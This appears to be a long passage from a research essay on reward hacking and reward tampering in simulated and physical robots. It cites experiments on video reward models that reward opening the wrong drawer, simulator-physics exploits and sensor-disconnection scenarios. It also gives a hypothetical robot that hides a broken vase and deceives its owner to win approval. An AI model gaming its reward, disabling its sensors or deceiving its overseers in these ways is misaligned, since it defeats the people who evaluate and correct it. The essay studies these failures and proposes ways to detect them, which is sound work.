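*From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) presents eight small grid worlds for testing whether agents can handle needs that have an upper limit. In one, an agent loses points if it has too little food or too much. In another, it has to balance food and drink, and extra food doesn't make up for thirst. Others add gold and silver, which the agent can collect without limit, or food that stops growing back if the agent eats it too fast. The agents train on one set of layouts and face new ones in the test.

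These worlds can show when an agent pursues a bounded need as if more were always better. Pihlakas argues that bounded goals also reduce the incentive for extreme actions, and that agents should not be able to game these benchmarks because the scoring combines several goals and gives diminishing returns. The first claim is consistent with how drive-reduction rewards are calculated. The second is harder to accept without a test in which agents try to cheat, especially since Metoyer's agents got stuck even with a bounded reward based on three needs.

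*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested language models on benchmarks of this kind with simplified observations, and found systematic failures that resemble runaway optimization. In a summary on the forum LessWrong, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta call it strange that language models have this problem too, since most earlier discussion was about agents trained by reinforcement learning. A bounded goal evidently doesn't ensure that an agent pursues it in a bounded way. But these failures involve pursuing something beneficial to excess rather than interfering with the reward signal, so they add little to the evidence on tampering.

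### Energy from nowhere

A simulated body also depends on simulated physics, and agents can exploit errors in that simulation. In the 1990s, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of jointed blocks. Some of those he selected for swimming twitched small body parts very fast, which gave them free energy because of errors in the simulator's arithmetic. Others, selected for jumping, knocked two of their own corners together, which triggered a collision bug that threw them into the air. After Sims fixed the errors, his creatures evolved movements that obeyed the laws of physics. Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and many co-authors later collected these and similar stories in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*.

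Learning agents can also find such errors. In OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiments, published in 2019, some hiders used faulty contact physics to push ramps out of the playing area so that the seekers couldn't use them. These examples show that an extensive search can find such errors, but not how often that happens.

Errors of this kind are hard to detect in a test of needs because the simulator itself is wrong. If twitching a joint charges a simulated battery, the battery really is full in the simulation, so comparing the stored reading with the true charge won't reveal the error. Tracking the energy the robot receives and spends can reveal it. Suppose a robot starts with 40 units, receives 20 from its dock and spends 30. It should have 30 left. If it has 55, then 25 units are unexplained, and the researchers should replay the episode to find their source. This check doesn't show whether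 a strategy learned in simulation works on real hardware.

### A test procedure

To test whether a simulated body protects its reward, a researcher can combine these lessons as follows, with the battery robot as an example.

1. Calculate the best plan on a version of the task small enough to solve exactly. Find the most reward the robot could get while doing its job, and the most it could get without doing it. If the job's best plan earns more than the starting drive, a purely homeostatic exploit can't be better than doing the job.
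2. Train one group of robots with an action that resets the stored battery reading, and a matching group for which the same action has no effect. Train a third group on the job's reward alone, to see whether the needs help at all.
3. Record the true charge separately, in a place that neither the robot nor its reward code can reach. Check the energy account as well.
4. Measure what a robot that acts at random would do. Metoyer's original label for tampering was at least one press per episode, and all 80 DoorKey runs with a reset met it, but so would a random agent. The share of steps spent on tampering is more informative because it doesn't grow with the length of an episode.
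5. Charge for the reset at several prices, including some just above the point where the best plan would stop using it. Metoyer's prices jumped from just below that point to almost nine times above it.
6. Use at least 20 runs per setting, with the same starting layouts and random seeds in each group. If robots solve a task 55% of the time, three runs have about a one in four chance of all succeeding or all failing, which would look like a clear result. Even 20 runs without a single exploit are compatible with a true rate of up to 17%.
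7. Repeat the main comparison with a second learning algorithm. Deposit the predictions somewhere that records the date.

The calculated best plan makes it possible to tell a bad reward from a learner that failed:

| The best plan | The trained robots | Likely problem | What to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the job | Do the job | None found at this level of search and access | Test stronger learners and easier access |
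| Does the job | Neglect it | The learner failed, as in Metoyer's experiments | Remove or price the reset, or change how the robot learns |
| Neglects the job | Neglect it | The reward favours the exploit | Change the reward, or make the exploit cost more |
| Neglects the job | Do the job | The robots haven't found the exploit, or they pursue other goals | Expose them to it and test again |

The last row is the easiest to misread because the robots seem safe even though their reward favours the exploit. A longer search or one accidental exposure could change their behaviour. A researcher who looked only at their job performance could not tell them apart from robots with a sound reward.

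The researcher can then test what a body adds by giving the stored needs real consequences. In one version of the simulation, a robot with an empty battery carries on as usual. In the other, its motors stop and the run ends, even if the stored reading is 100%. If fewer robots tamper in the second version, the consequences of an unmet need provide some protection. The robots also have to survive long enough to connect an empty battery with the reset they pressed hundreds of steps earlier. Discounting can leave such a distant breakdown with almost no effect on their choices, so the researcher should also vary the size of the battery.

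## Testing a robot body

A robot's reward often does not depend on the condition of its body. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) explains that robots trained by reinforcement learning usually get their reward from a person who labels each attempt or from code that engineers have tuned by hand. A newer option is a model that scores a video of the attempt against the instruction. A robot trained this way could run down its battery, overheat or wear out a joint without any change in its reward.

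Rewards based on video have been open to gaming for as long as people have used them. The gripper that only seemed to grasp objects was a simulated robot from 2017, and its reward came from people's judgements of short video clips. A learned model can now replace those people, but its judgements are still based only on the images.

### The wrong drawer

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICHACK*, tested how a robot arm exploits such a model. The instruction was to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. The reward came from Robometer, a model that uses eight video frames to estimate the probability that the robot has carried out the instruction. The frames came from a camera separate from the two that the robot used to see.

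The researchers started with a policy (the program that turns what a robot sees into movements) that had learned from demonstrations. They trained copies of it in simulation for 5,040 attempts each. Some copies got their reward from Robometer, and others from the simulator's record of how far the middle drawer had opened. An attempt succeeded if the middle drawer ended at least 54 mm open. An unsuccessful attempt was a "wrong-object failure" if the upper drawer opened by more than 20 mm.

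| | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| Change with Robometer's reward | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| Change with RoboReward-8B's reward | +5.9 points | +11.6 points |
| Change with the true completion signal | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

The 1.6-point rise with the true signal has a margin of error of 3.6 points, so it is consistent with no rise. Successes and wrong-object failures both rose in all five runs with Robometer's reward. RoboReward-8B, which Lee and colleagues built, had much the same effect, so the problem isn't unique to Robometer.

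This is gaming, because the camera and the reward model worked as designed. The upper drawer did open, and the model rewarded it.

Luo and colleagues then ran some of the policies on a real arm, a Franka Research 3, in front of a cabinet that matched the simulated one. They tested three trained policies for each reward, with 40 trials per policy:

| On the real arm (120 trials each) | Success | Wrong-object failures |
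|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained with Robometer's reward | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained with the true completion signal | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The two trained groups differed by 14.2 points in wrong-object failures, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 25 points. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain.

All the training took place in simulation, so the policies learned this exploit there and not on the real arm. The experiment shows that an exploit learned in simulation can persist on a real arm, but it does not show how often an arm trained only on hardware would develop one.

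There is weak evidence that such an arm would be at risk. Even before training, the policy opened the wrong drawer in 10 of its 120 trials on the real arm. The researchers scored videos of all 120 trials with Robometer, and those ten averaged 0.59, compared with 0.34 for successes and 0.10 overall. Training an arm on that reward would have strongly encouraged it to repeat the mistake.

### Why the usual checks passed

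Engineers commonly check whether a reward model scores successes above failures, and whether the robot succeeds more often after training. Robometer passed both checks.

For the first, suppose we pick one success and one failure at random from the starting policy's simulated attempts. Robometer gives the success the higher score 85% of the time, which looks good. But of the 424 failures, 352 were attempts in which the robot opened neither drawer far enough to count, and only 72 were wrong-object failures. Successes outscored the first group 91.4% of the time and the second only 53.9% of the time, little better than a coin toss. The average hides this because the easy cases are so common:

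(352 × 91.4% + 72 × 53.9%) / 424 ≈ 85%

The second check passed because training turned ineffective attempts into both successes and wrong-object failures. Luo and colleagues tracked this in a study that started from a different policy, comparing attempts from the same 512 starting conditions before and after training, across five runs. Of the attempts that had achieved little before training, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures.

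An engineer who watched only the success rate would have seen the robot improving. To notice the problem, someone has to count that particular failure with a measurement that doesn't come from the reward model.

### Predicting which mistakes will spread

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a rule that can be applied before training. Their training method raises the reward while limiting how far the policy moves from its original behaviour. For the policy that strikes this balance best, the share of attempts that end in a given outcome is proportional to

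old share × average of e^(k × reward)

where k measures how strongly training pushes towards reward. When the push is weak, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is higher than that of the outcomes it competes with.

In the drawer task, opening the wrong drawer can replace any other outcome. The average reward was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 for all attempts, which leaves about 0.18 for the remaining failures. If k is 2 and every attempt receives the average reward for its group, the formula predicts that successes rise from 17% to 30% and wrong-object failures from 14% to 23%, while the remaining failures fall from 69% to 47%. The trained policies reached about 27% successes and 25% wrong-object failures. The match is only rough because I chose k for illustration and real training also creates behaviour that the original policy never showed.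 But the calculation shows why a mistake can spread without scoring higher than success, as long as it scores higher than doing nothing useful.

Under strong optimization, the highest-scoring outcome comes to dominate. The researchers also tried a more restricted kind of training. The policy produces movements by refining random noise, so they left the policy unchanged and trained only a selector that chose which of 24 fixed noise sequences to feed it. In one such run with Robometer's reward, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 of 64 attempts and successes fell from 12 to 4, so in this case the success rate would have revealed the problem.

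Luo and colleagues tested the rule better in a second task, for which they wrote down their predictions before training. The robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The starting policy chose a cube mainly by its position, so when it stacked the decoy, it did so instead of stacking the target. The relevant comparison was therefore between those two outcomes. When the decoy was nearly the same red, Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made from the second position, whichever cube the robot had used. The researchers therefore predicted that wrong stacks would become more common if the decoy was in the second position and the target in the first.

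In that arrangement, wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% of attempts. When the two cubes swapped places, wrong stacks fell from 18% to zero. As the researchers had predicted, they also fell from 18% to zero when the target was in the first position but training used both the near-red decoy and a blue one. The robot and the reward model were the same in every test, so a single test with a convenient arrangement of objects would be poor evidence that a robot's reward is safe.

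The rule gave the right answer in all nine studies where the researchers applied it to full training, and in seven they made the prediction in advance. It needs only 120 to 512 attempts by the untrained policy, with each outcome labelled. A simulator can supply the labels, and on hardware a person can label the outcomes by watching videos.

### A repair that needs a simulator

If opening the upper drawer earns reward because it shows up in the video, one remedy is to remove the movement from the video. After each simulated attempt, Luo and colleagues copied the state of the simulation, moved every object not named in the instruction back to its starting position, and rendered the frames again. Robometer then scored the new frames.

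On the drawer task, successes rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9, about the same as with the true signal. On the real arm, the policies trained this way succeeded about as often as the original Robometer policies but made wrong-object failures in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for the originals. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, wrong stacks fell from 20% to zero while successes rose from 19% to 82%.

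Redrawing the final scene without moving anything back did not help, so the improvement came from moving the objects back. Withholding the reward whenever another object moved didn't work for the drawers, because successful attempts often nudged neighbouring ones.

An engineer who trains a robot entirely on hardware can't use this repair directly, because there is no saved copy of the world to edit and film again. Alternatives include labels from people and a position sensor on each drawer. Physical training may give the robot fewer chances to find an exploit, but it may also make an exploit harder to remove.

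### Learning on a real arm

Lee and colleagues did train a robot on hardware, and their results are the best evidence here in favour of camera-based rewards. They used a WidowX 250 arm with two tasks, putting a toy monkey on a towel and pulling out a drawer. Each run lasted 6,000 steps, with at most 70 steps per attempt, so the arm had at least 86 attempts. They then measured success over 20 trials:

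| Source of reward | Toy monkey | Drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward-8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

RoboReward-8B grades each attempt from 1 to 5. On a set of real-robot videos with grades that people had checked, it was off by 0.67 on average, compared with 0.91 for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a general robotics model from Google DeepMind. A robot trained with RoboReward-8B's grades also succeeded more often than one trained with Gemini's.

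Twenty trials give only a rough estimate of the success rate. Ten successes, for example, are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 27% to 73%. But the improvements with RoboReward-8B are too large to be explained by chance, so a learned reward can teach a real robot arm to follow its instructions.

It's less clear how much the arm exploited its reward. On the drawer task, only four of the 20 trials failed, so wrong-object failures can't have been common. On the monkey task, ten trials failed, and the success rate alone isn't enough to tell whether the arm fumbled harmlessly or convincingly imitated success. RoboReward-8B did reward such imitations in Luo and colleagues' simulation, where it gave an average of 0.95 both for opening the right drawer and for opening the wrong one.

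That is surprising because Lee and colleagues had trained the model to notice such differences. Most robot recordings show successes, so they made artificial failures by pairing a successful video with an instruction it didn't fulfil, and by cutting videos short. This greatly improved accuracy on their own test, but evidently not enough to protect the drawer task.

The arm also had fewer chances to go wrong than the simulated robots, because it made far fewer attempts and its learning algorithm only adjusted the noise fed into a fixed policy. Neither limit guarantees safety. Luo and colleagues got their most lopsided drawer results from a selector that could only choose among 24 noise sequences.

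### How reliable reward models are

*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 such methods and tests 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots. The strongest evaluators are good at picking the best of several finished attempts, but much worse at lowering the score when something goes wrong partway through. General-purpose models often detect when a robot drops an object but rarely detect when it puts one in the wrong place, because a wrong placement, unlike a drop, looks like progress.

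In one video, a robot that was supposed to reshelve books knocked the shelf over. Liang and colleagues compared nine evaluators on this video. Five gave lower scores when the shelf fell, but two ended with higher scores than before the fall. A popular accuracy test would miss this kind of error because it only measures whether scores rise steadily during successful demonstrations. A program that reported only the elapsed time would therefore get a perfect result.

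More cameras sometimes help. All five evaluators designed to take several views separately did better with an obstructed camera and two others than with a clear camera alone. An extra camera works like a bodily check, and might have revealed that the gripper only appeared to hold its object. It would help less with the wrong drawer, because every camera would show the drawer correctly and the error is in matching the picture to the instruction.

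The wording of an instruction can change a robot's reward even when its body, surroundings and behaviour stay the same. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) reworded the instruction for each video without changing its meaning. When the wording switched between describing the action and describing the result, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rated the same attempt a success under one wording and a failure under another for 61% of the videos. RoboReward-8B did so for 11%.

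How much these errors matter depends on what the score is for. Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Checker*, a survey of roughly 150 ways to check robot behaviour, point out that occasional errors are tolerable when choosing among existing recordings, because they average out. But training steers the robot towards whatever earns a high score, so a single exploitable error may be enough to mislead it. Liang and colleagues likewise conclude that a reward model has to be more accurate the harder a policy optimises against it, and that none they tested is good enough to guide a robot continuously during a task. They also cite a study by Tian and others in which learned reward models scored a real robot too highly for unsafe behaviour, or for behaviour that only superficially resembled the task.

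Wan and colleagues describe research on how far a robot can optimise against a learned checker as largely undeveloped. Their search for papers ended in early July 2026, so it did not cover Luo and colleagues' experiments. They suggest a test in which several other models, none of them involved in training, rescore the robot's behaviour:

share of the gain that is real = gain according to the other models / gain according to the training model

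A result near 1 would mean that the other models' scores also show the improvement, and a result near 0 would mean that they don't. The test is informative only if the other models make different mistakes. Robometer and RoboReward-8B both score the wrong drawer about as highly as the right one, so RoboReward-8B would probably also give high scores to much of the false improvement that Robometer produces. A cheap sensor on the middle drawer would be a better check than another model trained on similar videos.

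### Rewards from the robot's own condition

The case for embodiment is about rewards of a different kind, which depend on the state of the robot itself. Engineers have built several systems along these lines:

- Charge. In the Cyber Rodent project, which Kenji Doya and Eiji Uchibe described in 2005, small wheeled robots learned to find battery packs that served as their food.
- Effort and contact. In 2021, Nikita Rudin and others trained a four-legged robot to walk with a reward that included penalties for joint torque and for collisions.
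- Heat. In 2025, a Disney team described a walking robot version of the snowman Olaf, whose small neck motors could overheat under its costume. They gave the policy the motor temperatures and added a penalty for letting them get too high.
- Damage. In 2017, Johannes Kuehn and Sami Haddadin described an artificial nervous system that makes a robot arm pull back from harmful contact, with stronger reactions to more severe "pain". This is a reflex and not a learned reward.

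Researchers designed these projects to make robots recharge, walk, stay cool and avoid injury, not to test whether the robots would fake their rewards. A motor that runs cooler after training is evidence that the penalty works under ordinary conditions. It provides little evidence about whether a robot would tamper with its reward, since a policy that can only send commands to the joints cannot directly rewrite a temperature reading.

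Gaming is possible even without that access. A robot might do it in ways like these:

| Condition | What the reward might measure | A possible way to game it |
|---|---|---|
| Charge | Battery voltage | Stop the motors, so that the voltage recovers |
| Heat | Temperature of certain motors | Shift the load to a motor with no thermometer |
| Contact damage | Force on the fingertips | Push with an elbow that has no sensor |
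| Wear | An estimate from load and running time | Favour movements whose wear the estimate understates |

Wear is the hardest of these to reward accurately, because it builds up slowly inside the joints and engineers usually have to estimate it.

Luo and colleagues' rule can also be tried on a reward of this kind. Suppose that the battery robot's reward is the change in its charge reading, and that each trial begins with its motors running. In 100 trials before training, it docks 10 times for an average reward of 50, rests 30 times for an average of 3 as the voltage recovers, and drives around 60 times for an average of −8. The overall average is

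(10 × 50 + 30 × 3 − 60 × 8) / 100 = 1.1

Resting adds no charge but earns more than this, so it should become more common at first. It should become rarer again once the robot docks often enough to raise its overall average above 3. The drawer exploit has no such limit, because opening the wrong drawer scores nearly as high as the best available outcome. A condition-based reward is therefore safer if real charging earns much more than any fake charging. Engineers can check this with the wall meter. They can also test for tampering by giving the robot access to the sensor wires or the stored reading.

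A reward for charge has a clear advantage over a camera-based reward for opening drawers because it doesn't require a model to work out which object an instruction refers to. But it only teaches the robot to stay charged. A robot that should also open the middle drawer needs a separate reward for that, and the drawer reward is no harder to exploit, however well the body protects the charge reward.

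### Circuits that used unplanned physics

A simulated robot can exploit errors in the simulator's physics, which a physical robot can't do. But real hardware has physical effects its designers didn't plan for, and a search process can exploit those.

In the 1990s, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex evolved a circuit on a reconfigurable chip to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one. The circuit could use 100 of the chip's cells and had no clock, the component that normally keeps a digital circuit in step. A computer loaded each candidate onto the real chip, measured how well it separated the tones, and bred new candidates from the best. After about 5,000 generations of 50 candidates, the circuit worked almost perfectly. Some cells had no connected path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when Thompson disabled them. They apparently influenced their neighbours through some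 electrical effect that the chip's designers had not intended anyone to use. The circuit also worked less well on a different part of the chip.

Thompson's circuit really did distinguish the tones, so it wasn't exploiting its reward. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described a true exploit in 2002. They were trying to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates its own regular signal, and scored candidates on their output signal. Some candidates scored well by acting as radio receivers. They used tracks on the circuit board as an aerial to pick up signals from nearby computers, which they then amplified.

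The evolutionary process was given no information about the computers in the room, and a simulation of the circuit alone would not have included them. Moving from a simulator to physical hardware can therefore remove some ways to fake a reward while adding others that the simulator left out.

These experiments also show that hardware trials don't have to be slow. Thompson's search ran about 250,000 tests of a few seconds each, which took a few weeks. A chip can be rewritten instantly, isn't damaged by a bad candidate and starts each test afresh. It is as physical as a robot arm, but it has almost none of the constraints that might make a body protect reward signals from exploitation.

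Repeating the test with another copy of the robot, in another room and at another temperature, can reveal exploits that depend on a particular place or device. If Bird and Layzell had switched off the nearby computers, their false oscillators would have lost their signal. This test would miss the wrong-drawer exploit, because it depends on an error in the reward model, which every copy would share.

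### What hardware adds

Wan and colleagues note that trials on a real robot arm take physical time and that a single wrong action can damage the machine. Simulation can avoid both problems. If each attempt and its reset took one minute, the 5,040 attempts in one of Luo and colleagues' training runs would take a real arm three and a half days of nonstop work, and eight such runs would take four weeks.

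Slow trials can help protect against a rare exploit, but they are little help against a mistake that the robot already makes. At one try a minute, the robot would need 48 days to make the 69,000 tries that give it an even chance of discovering the one-in-100,000 exploit considered earlier. In that time, the arm may well break or its owner may notice something odd. But the untrained policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of its trials on the real arm. At that rate, it has about a 97% chance of doing so at least once in 40 trials.

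Wear and damage deter a robot only if its reward reflects them, and a camera-based reward usually doesn't. Laboratories also provide many resets that a living body doesn't get. In Luo and colleagues' hardware trials, the drawers went back to their starting positions before every attempt, which took laboratory time but carried no penalty for the robot.

Training in simulation removes most of the remaining burdens, including the risk of damaging a real leg. Lee and colleagues observe that most early work on robot reinforcement learning involved training policies in simulation and then moving them to real machines. Rudin and others trained thousands of simulated copies of their walking robot at once, and in under four minutes it learned to cross flat ground.

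Engineers often vary friction, weight and lighting during such training so that the policy doesn't depend on the details of one simulated world. This should also discourage exploits that rely on a precise error in the simulator. It does nothing about an error in the reward model, which is the same in every version of the simulation. What happens to an exploit when the policy moves to hardware depends on its cause:

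| Cause of the exploit | Example | After the move to hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the simulated physics | Twitching a joint creates energy | Stops working |
| Error in the reward model | Opening the wrong drawer earns credit | Can keep working, as on the Franka arm |
| Property of the robot's own sensors | Voltage recovers when the motors stop | Keeps working, but training can find it only if the simulator includes the effect |
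| Physical effect missing from the simulator | A circuit picks up a computer's signal | Becomes available for the first time |

A test in simulation can't reveal exploits of the last kind, and a short test on hardware will probably miss rare ones of any kind. The most informative approach is to train the policy in simulation, let it continue learning on the real robot, and use a sensor that isn't used to compute the reward to count both true successes and failures that look like successes throughout. If the robot stops learning once it leaves the simulator, slow trials and the risk of damage can't affect which exploits it learns.

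## Choosing between no body, a simulated body and a robot body for a brain-like AI

A developer of a brain-like AI can leave it as software without a body, give it a simulated body with needs, or build it a robot body. Most researchers who favour a body expect it to improve learning, give the AI's goals some meaning or make it care about others. Those benefits may be worth having, but they aren't evidence that a body would protect the AI's reward signal from exploitation.

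### What advocates of embodiment expect

*Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (Man and Damasio, 2019) proposes robots that regulate their internal state as living things do. Such a robot would have its own goal of self-preservation, in addition to any goals people give it. Man and Damasio want soft materials because, as Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* explains, a robot with soft skin full of sensors could detect a cut that threatens its insides and start a repair, whereas paper cuts don't threaten a metal robot. They expect these machines to have an equivalent of feeling, to work better across a range of environments, and to help researchers study consciousness and intelligence.

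Some of this doesn't need a soft body, or any body. *Need is All You Need* (Man, Damasio and Neven, 2022) describes a neural network, built in ordinary software, that classifies images of handwritten digits while the digits raise or lower its learning rate. What the network sees can therefore harm its ability to learn. This design helped the network learn when the relation between images and labels kept changing, and helped most when the changes were fastest.

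Christov-Moore and colleagues base their case for generalisation and care on empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions determine what happens next. If S is the outcome and A the action, it depends on

I(S; A) = H(S) − H(S|A)

where H is uncertainty in bits. An agent that picks evenly among four actions, each with a different and certain outcome, has 2 − 0 = 2 bits. A dead agent has 0, because nothing it does makes a difference. An agent that wants high empowerment therefore has to stay alive, and may need others to stay alive too.

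The roadmap by Mineault and colleagues also proposes a different approach, the embodied digital twin. Researchers would record an animal's brain activity and behaviour, train a model to predict both, and connect the model to a simulated copy of the animal's body so that the model's actions change what it senses next. In one early example, a network learned to make a virtual rat imitate the movements of real rats, and its internal activity came to resemble activity in the real rats' movement circuits. A human twin is much further off. Public archives hold about 100,000 hours of brain recordings, but the recordings of single neurons come mostly from zebrafish and mice.

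It is also unclear how to tell whether a twin is accurate. Small errors add up, so even a good twin may soon behave differently from the real animal, just as a good climate model can't forecast the weather on a particular day. Mineault and colleagues therefore discuss a looser test, in which a judge tries to tell the virtual animal's behaviour from a real animal's in a range of environments.

The safety argument for digital twins is that only a small share of all possible intelligent systems are safe, and that having to match a real brain and body may rule out many of the unsafe ones. Mineault and colleagues say this argument depends on assumptions that are hard to evaluate. An accurate twin of a person would presumably share the person's weakness for drugs. It would also lack the protection of a skull, so anyone with access to the computer could stimulate its reward circuits by editing a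 number.

*On the possibility of deep alignment* (Kiefer, 2025) makes the most direct claim about exploitation, which is that a digital agent has no reason to pass up a fake reward once it is capable enough to find one. Kiefer calls copying the brain's cost functions "precisely half the story", because those functions only constrain a more basic tendency of living things to vary and explore. Random fluctuations in brain cells contribute to an animal's behavior, whereas digital computers are built to suppress such fluctuations. Kiefer concludes that a digital agent is motivated only by its reward function.

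Kiefer's argument is about hardware more than bodies. A robot run by an ordinary computer chip would have the same problem as plain software, so none of the developer's three options would satisfy Kiefer. Kiefer offers no experiments to support the argument, and there are two reasons to doubt it. First, humans have the right kind of hardware and still become addicted, which Kiefer acknowledges but treats as a pathology. Second, a digital planner of the kind Byrnes describes would have a reason to refuse a fake reward because of the goals it had already learned.

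### Substitutes for a body

The six properties of a body hinder different exploits, and each has some substitute in software:

| Property | Exploits it hinders | Can a simulated body supply it? | Can plain software supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs return | Collecting one reward without limit | Yes | Yes, if the code pays for reducing a stored shortfall and deducts when the shortfall grows |
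| Actions cost time and energy | Fakes that take many attempts or constant repetition | Yes, if the simulated energy can run out | Yes, with a price on each reset or a limit on computing time |
| Damage is possible | Fakes that harm the agent's own sensors or limbs | Yes, if sensors and motors get worse with damage | Partly, with penalties or a lasting loss of some ability, such as learning speed |
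| Several senses have to agree | Fakes that fool one sense | Yes, but all the senses share the simulator's errors | Yes, with independent sensors or graders |
| One life with no reset | Long searches by trial and error | Yes, if nobody restores a saved copy | Yes, on the same condition |
| Reward machinery is hard to reach | Tampering | Yes, if the agent can't change the simulator | Yes, if a separate process that the agent can't write to calculates the reward |

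Simulated damage can be detailed. Christov-Moore and colleagues suggest blurring an agent's senses as damage builds up, weakening its motors, tying the sharpness of its vision to its stored energy, and limiting its computation when it is hungry or overheated. A simulated agent with these features would be impaired if it neglected its needs, even if it had falsified the stored numbers, as long as it couldn't also falsify the variables that cause the damage.

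A robot body has the advantage that some consequences hold without anyone programming them. An empty battery stops the motors even if nobody wrote a rule for it. In software, someone has to think of each consequence and write it correctly, and an agent that gains access to the code can remove it. But the advantage of hardware covers only the consequences that physics imposes, so a robot can still get a high reward for opening the wrong drawer.

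Two of the software substitutes have some experimental support. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, agents went back to solving the puzzle in every run when resets carried a modest penalty. Beigi and colleagues' coding model mostly stopped exploiting its tests when they closed all the loopholes, though it quickly started again when the loopholes came back. Neither experiment compared the substitute with a body, so we can't say which works better. But the software measures are much cheaper than building a body, which is a good reason to try them first.

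### Three rewards: charge, damage and approval

Whether a body is worth having depends on which reward it is meant to protect. The easiest case is a reward for keeping a battery charged. A robot's battery holds an amount of energy that several instruments can measure, and the robot stops when the energy runs out. With a robot body, this reward therefore depends on a real quantity, provided the robot can't change the stored reading. An AI that will never have a battery doesn't need charge, so rewarding it for charge would mean inventing a need just to protect the reward for meeting it.

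Damage to a robot is also physical, so engineers can detect it by running a thin wire through the robot's skin so that a cut breaks the circuit. But the agent may disable the signal without repairing the damage, as Brand's patients did with their warning shocks.

Suppose that squeezing through a gap saves a robot 8 units of effort but tears its skin, for which it gets a penalty of 20. It loses 12 overall, so it goes around. If it can unplug the skin sensor for 5 units of effort, it gains 3 from the first squeeze and 8 from each later one. Engineers can respond by applying the same penalty of 20 whenever the sensor goes silent, just as a burglar alarm goes off when its wire is cut. But the robot could still connect a dummy that imitates healthy skin. If the dummy takes 50 units of effort, the robot has a net gain by the seventh squeeze. The robot's body gives the sensor real damage to detect,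 but it doesn't stop the robot from disconnecting the sensor.

Social approval is different because it is in somebody else's mind. The brain's innate circuits can't read learned concepts such as popularity, so they rely on simpler cues. In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes mentions evidence that the human brainstem directs a newborn's attention to faces and speech. An AI rewarded for approval would likewise need a cue, such as a smile, a warm voice or a high rating.

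A body can help a little with such cues. A robot that sees, hears and touches a person is harder to fool with a photograph than a program that receives one image. But suppose the robot breaks a vase, hides the pieces and tells its owner that all is well. The owner smiles, sounds pleased and pats it on the head. The robot correctly detects her approval through all three senses, but she approves only because she believes what it told her. Extra senses can't reveal that she would disapprove if she knew about the vase.

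A better check is to tell the owner what happened and ask her again, or to have someone else inspect the house. Neither requires the AI to have a body. Both can fail if the AI persuades the owner not to mind or deceives the inspector too, so approval remains hard to protect.

### Why approval matters most for human-like values

If the aim is an AI with human-like values, approval and other social rewards matter more than rewards tied to battery charge or physical damage. Byrnes attributes love, guilt, loyalty and the sense of justice to innate social drives, which he lists separately from hunger and pain. He observes that high-functioning sociopaths seem to lack some of these social drives, although they understand the world well. Sociopaths also have ordinary human bodies, so hunger, pain and mortality are evidently not enough to make someone care about other people.

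Upbringing alone doesn't supply social drives either. *Two paths forward*, a later post in Byrnes's series, says it is a mistake to think that raising an AI in a loving human family is enough to make it safe. A squirrel raised in such a family would have a body, affection and good examples, but we wouldn't expect it to develop a sense of fairness. On Byrnes's account, developers would have to build in social drives deliberately, as they would hunger and pain.

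Christov-Moore and colleagues' evidence for care fits this better than it fits their own emphasis on embodiment. They cite an experiment with pairs of simulated agents, each of which had to meet its own needs to survive. Agents helped their partner only when their own drive included the partner's shortfall, and being able to see the partner's condition was not enough.

Suppose an agent has a shortfall of 2 and its partner has one of 6. Sharing food would raise the agent's shortfall to 3 and lower the partner's to 3. If only the agent's own shortfall counts toward its reward, sharing earns it −1. If both shortfalls count equally, the total falls from 8 to 6 and sharing earns it 2. The agent has the same vulnerable body in both cases, so the difference comes from what the designer chose to reward.

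That experiment also avoids the difficulty with approval, because a simulator can supply the partner's exact shortfall. An AI that lives with people would have to estimate their needs from what they say and do. If its reward depends on that estimate, it can get reward by changing what people say instead of meeting their needs.

### A body's failure as the final check

Advocates of embodiment can reply that a body can fail whatever its sensors report. A robot can write "full" into its battery's memory, but this doesn't add any charge to run its motors. An agent that neglects its real needs will eventually stop working, however well it fakes its signals.

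Kiefer concedes that destruction matters to an agent's motivation only if the agent anticipates it and associates it with a high cost or low reward. An agent can fail to anticipate its destruction, or can anticipate it without associating it with a high cost or low reward.

The first is foresight. Suppose a robot would earn 450 more reward by faking a full battery for 30 days than by docking, but faking would then ruin it, when it could otherwise have earned 40 a day for another 970 days. Ruin would lose it 38,800, far more than it gained. But if the robot thinks the chance of ruin is only 1%, the expected loss is 388 and faking looks worthwhile. It will be deterred only if it puts the chance above about 1.2%. A robot with only one life can't learn about this danger from its own death, so it has to work it out, be told, or learn from smaller breakdowns.

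Second, the robot has to care about the loss. A robot that plans only 30 days ahead would ignore the 38,800 even if it were certain of it, and discounting has a similar effect on robots that plan further ahead. A homeostatic reward doesn't automatically solve this, because an agent whose needs are all met gains no more reward by staying alive. The designer has to add a penalty for dying, for example by treating death as a very large shortfall.

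Christov-Moore and colleagues have a good answer to the problem of making an agent care about its own death. They cite simulated agents that try to keep as many different futures open as possible. Death closes off all of those futures, so the agents avoid it without any separate reward for survival. They explore freely when they are safe and go straight to food when their energy is low. An agent with this kind of drive would care about its death, but only if it foresaw it.

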